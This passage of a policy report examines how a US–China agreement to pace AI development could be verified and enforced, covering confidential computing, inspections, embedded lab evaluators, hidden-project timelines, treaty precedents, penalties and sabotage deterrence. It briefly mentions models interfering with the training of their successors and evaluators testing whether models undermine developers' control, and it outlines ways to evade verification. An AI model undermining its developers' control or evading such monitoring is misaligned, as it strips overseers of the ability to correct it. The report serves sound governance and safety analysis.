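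2. The lab later brings the original data, program and model to a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes and test whether it complied with the rules.
4. Each country learns the result without seeing the other's data or tests.

Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the recorded work and check whether the results match. If a lab had falsified 5% of its records, repeating 59 pieces of work would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If it had falsified only 1%, inspectors would need to repeat about 300 for the same chance.

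The same records could show which model a lab had used for research, and so whether it had observed a waiting period or used only older models. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists this among the claims that verification tools might support. Amodo is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment, and the team will publish its failures as well as its successes.

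Some of the technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants kept their data secret from one another. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but warns against assuming it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

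For that, Harack and colleagues favor separate recording devices on the network, which both countries could inspect. They think engineers might design and install these in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach most of the world's chips. But nobody yet knows how much it would cost to install the devices at scale, and a data center with 100,000 chips is far larger than a single rack.

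Neither country would learn the other's secrets if the system worked perfectly, but a failure could let someone steal both countries' best models from the neutral data center. A lab could also evade the system by running forbidden work on chips that the recording equipment didn't cover, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring in person.

Even complete records might not show what the work was for. The code that Zhipu's agent wrote, for example, could serve customers or speed up research. Inspectors could run a program in the neutral data center that reads the agents' transcripts and reports only how much of the work was AI research, but the two countries would first have to agree on what counts as AI research. Harack and colleagues say more research is needed on checking what people ask AI models and what the models answer.

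### Researchers and whistleblowers

Interviews could reveal some of what isn't in the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted research and track where they worked afterward. There would be reason to investigate if several well-known researchers left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone.

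Governments could arrange interviews faster than they could build recording equipment. But a researcher might reveal trade secrets, or lie to protect family at home, especially since the draft lets the researcher's own government supervise the interview. Harack and colleagues would use interviews in addition to technical checks.

Whistleblowers can reveal sites that nobody was looking for. MIRI's draft would cancel secrecy contracts that prevented people from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A government could respond by choosing staff for their loyalty, preventing them from traveling, and dividing the work so that few of them understood it.

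AI agents could make these methods much weaker. A secret project in 2024 would have needed hundreds of good researchers, any of whom might have revealed it. A project that automates its research needs fewer people, and one that reached full RSI, when it would be most dangerous, would need hardly any.

A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The country could not remove 10,000 chips unseen in that time, but it could easily delete files.

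The draft also has a serious flaw in that its executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases this procedure, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

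### Evaluators inside the labs

People who work inside a lab are best placed to see how much of its research AI is doing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. By then the lab may have been using the model for months, and the model could have interfered with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development.

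In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders need this access because the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can remove confidential information, but METR can disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

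OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, each with a narrower task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms.

| Group | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A team of six spends four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
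| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than promised. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

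These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a frontier lab. But a company that chooses its evaluators and sets the scope of their work could hide a forbidden project from them. A law could require companies to admit evaluators and let them choose what to examine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

Using evaluators to enforce a treaty would be harder. Beijing has little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's report about an American lab, particularly if the lab can remove evidence from it. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China place their own auditors in high-risk organizations. Each government would trust its own auditors much more, but those auditors would also see a lot worth copying. Anthropic is unlikely to want to show Chinese officials the material it removed from METR's report. A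 neutral data center could keep more of that material secret, but auditors wouldn't learn what they might from watching how a lab works.

### How long a hidden project would need

Software research is the hardest thing to verify. A better training method may be only a few pages of code, which someone can write on an ordinary computer and send anywhere. Satellites can't detect it, and the chips used to test it may also be running similar, permitted work.

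Better methods also shrink the data center that a secret project needs. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but one with 120 might fit in a few rooms. A ban on research would slow this decline only if people obeyed it.

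How quickly inspectors need to find a secret project depends on how fast the project can advance. Suppose a country seven months behind the frontier, the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured, signs an agreement and cheats, and that cheating is worthwhile only if it gets the country six months ahead. The country then has to gain 13 months of progress, measured at the old pace. The table shows how long that would take.

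| Speed of the secret project compared with a leading lab before the agreement | Everyone else stops | Everyone else continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52 months | never |
| The same | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three times as fast | 4.3 months | 5.2 months |

If governments needed three months to confirm a suspicion and respond, they would have ten months to notice a project that kept moving at the old pace after everyone else had stopped. They would have about 40 days to notice one moving three times as fast, so a register that countries update every 90 days would be too slow. An American project that started at the frontier would have only six months of progress to make instead of 13. At three times the old pace, it would finish in two months, before anyone could respond.

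Stricter limits require better detection. A small secret project running at a quarter of the old pace would fall further behind if everyone else slowed to half speed, but would eventually overtake them if they stopped. A halt is easier to verify, though, because inspectors can more easily check that chips are off than check what running chips are doing.

The fastest projects may be the hardest to hide, because a project going three times as fast as a leading lab would probably need a lot of chips for experiments. A small site could manage that speed only if AI made research much less dependent on large experiments. Nobody knows whether AI will do that, so it is hard to say how much protection chip inspections would give.

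A country could also cheat in two stages. It could spend years improving its methods at a scale too small to detect, then seize its own declared data centers and use those methods there. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in under three hours. Inspectors would notice, but governments could not respond in time to stop that run, so they would need to stop the country from using the result.

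### Missiles and biological weapons

The strategic arms treaties are the best precedent for checking an agreement between rivals. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged the coordinates of their weapons, shared measurements from missile tests, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years after the treaty took effect. Missiles are large and easy to count, and neither country could gain much by hiding a few.

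The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, expanded its weapons program under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

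American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the program, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. Getting a convincing witness from an organization that large had taken well over a decade, and a secret AI project might need to stay hidden for only a year.

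RSI resembles biological weapons research more than missiles, because a small team can do dangerous work inside an organization that also does useful work with the same equipment and many of the same methods. Only the people involved might know what the work is for. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI labs could object to inspections on the same grounds.

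Frontier AI currently needs many thousands of specialized chips from a few factories, a bottleneck that biological weapons research did not have in the 1970s. An agreement could rely on counting chips, much as START relied on counting missiles. This would work best if it began while self-improvement still needed large data centers, and it would become less reliable each time a new method reduced the number of chips required.

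Inspections didn't guarantee compliance with the missile treaties either. Inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of having developed a banned missile.

### Penalties and the supply of chips

Enforcement has received less attention than detection. Two surveys, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), leave how to respond to violations for future research.

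The larger the penalty for cheating, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter it. Suppose a government values successful cheating at 10 and would lose 2 if caught. Cheating is unattractive only if the chance of getting caught is more than 10 in 12, or about 83%. If the penalty rises to 10, the threshold falls to 50%. A government that seriously fears losing control of its own AI values successful cheating less, so weaker inspections and penalties might deter it.

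MIRI's draft begins with mild responses, since some apparent violations would be mistakes. A country that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The executive council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. The council acts by consensus here too, so it could punish smaller countries, but it could punish the United States or China only with that country's consent. Each would therefore have to rely on its own measures against the other.

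The mildest direct response to a violation is for the other side to stop complying too. This threat deters cheating if both governments want to avoid a race, but a violator that already has a six-month lead has less to fear from racing. The other side therefore has to respond early, which is another reason to find violations quickly.

The United States and its allies could also cut off China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. China has some leverage through its exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. But a country can keep using the chips it already has for several years, so an embargo would do little to stop a project that needed only one year. An American embargo also becomes less threatening as Chinese chips improve.

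A faster method would be to make chips stop working unless both governments regularly renewed their permission. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centers, and putting important data centers in third countries that could seize them. They leave all of these measures out of the draft. Secure features of this kind would probably take two to five years to develop, and either country might use them for blackmail. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected remote shutdown and tracking features in one of its chips, but Nvidia denied that the chip had them. China would probably accept such features only if American data centers had them too.

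### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would first spy on a project, then perhaps secretly corrupt its training or damage its equipment. If this failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers. A government that expected this response would have less reason to attempt dominance. The threat doesn't depend on a treaty. They argue it already exists, because no major power could safely let a rival gain complete superiority.

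MIRI's draft would include similar threats in a treaty. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a country trying to build superintelligence. The attacking member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

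Those precedents are weak, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The victim might not believe the attacker would stop there, even if the attacker had publicly said it would. Any government would find it very hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after foreign missiles had hit its territory.

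Sabotage could also fail. A lab can keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying a data center would delay the project without erasing the project's work. After a failed attack, the victim would know that its rival feared its progress and would probably hide its remaining work better. Even a successful cyberattack might spread to hospitals or power companies that used the same systems.

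It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, without an obvious event like a nuclear test, and a government could easily mistake a commercial training run for an attempt at superintelligence. Waiting for better evidence might leave it too late to stop a real attempt, but attacking on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The new US–China channel for reporting AI incidents could help prevent such mistakes once it is working.

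The threat of sabotage is more credible if each country's chips are in a few known places, as they would be under MIRI's draft. Both countries would then be vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept themselves vulnerable to each other's missiles by limiting missile defenses in 1972. But a government that feared an attack would have strong reason to spread out its chips, bury them and leave some off the register. To keep its chips in the open, it would have to believe that its rival would attack only in response to cheating.

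Sabotage works best against large data centers, which are also the easiest projects to find. Even a country willing to risk war could not sabotage a few hundred chips without knowing which building they were in.
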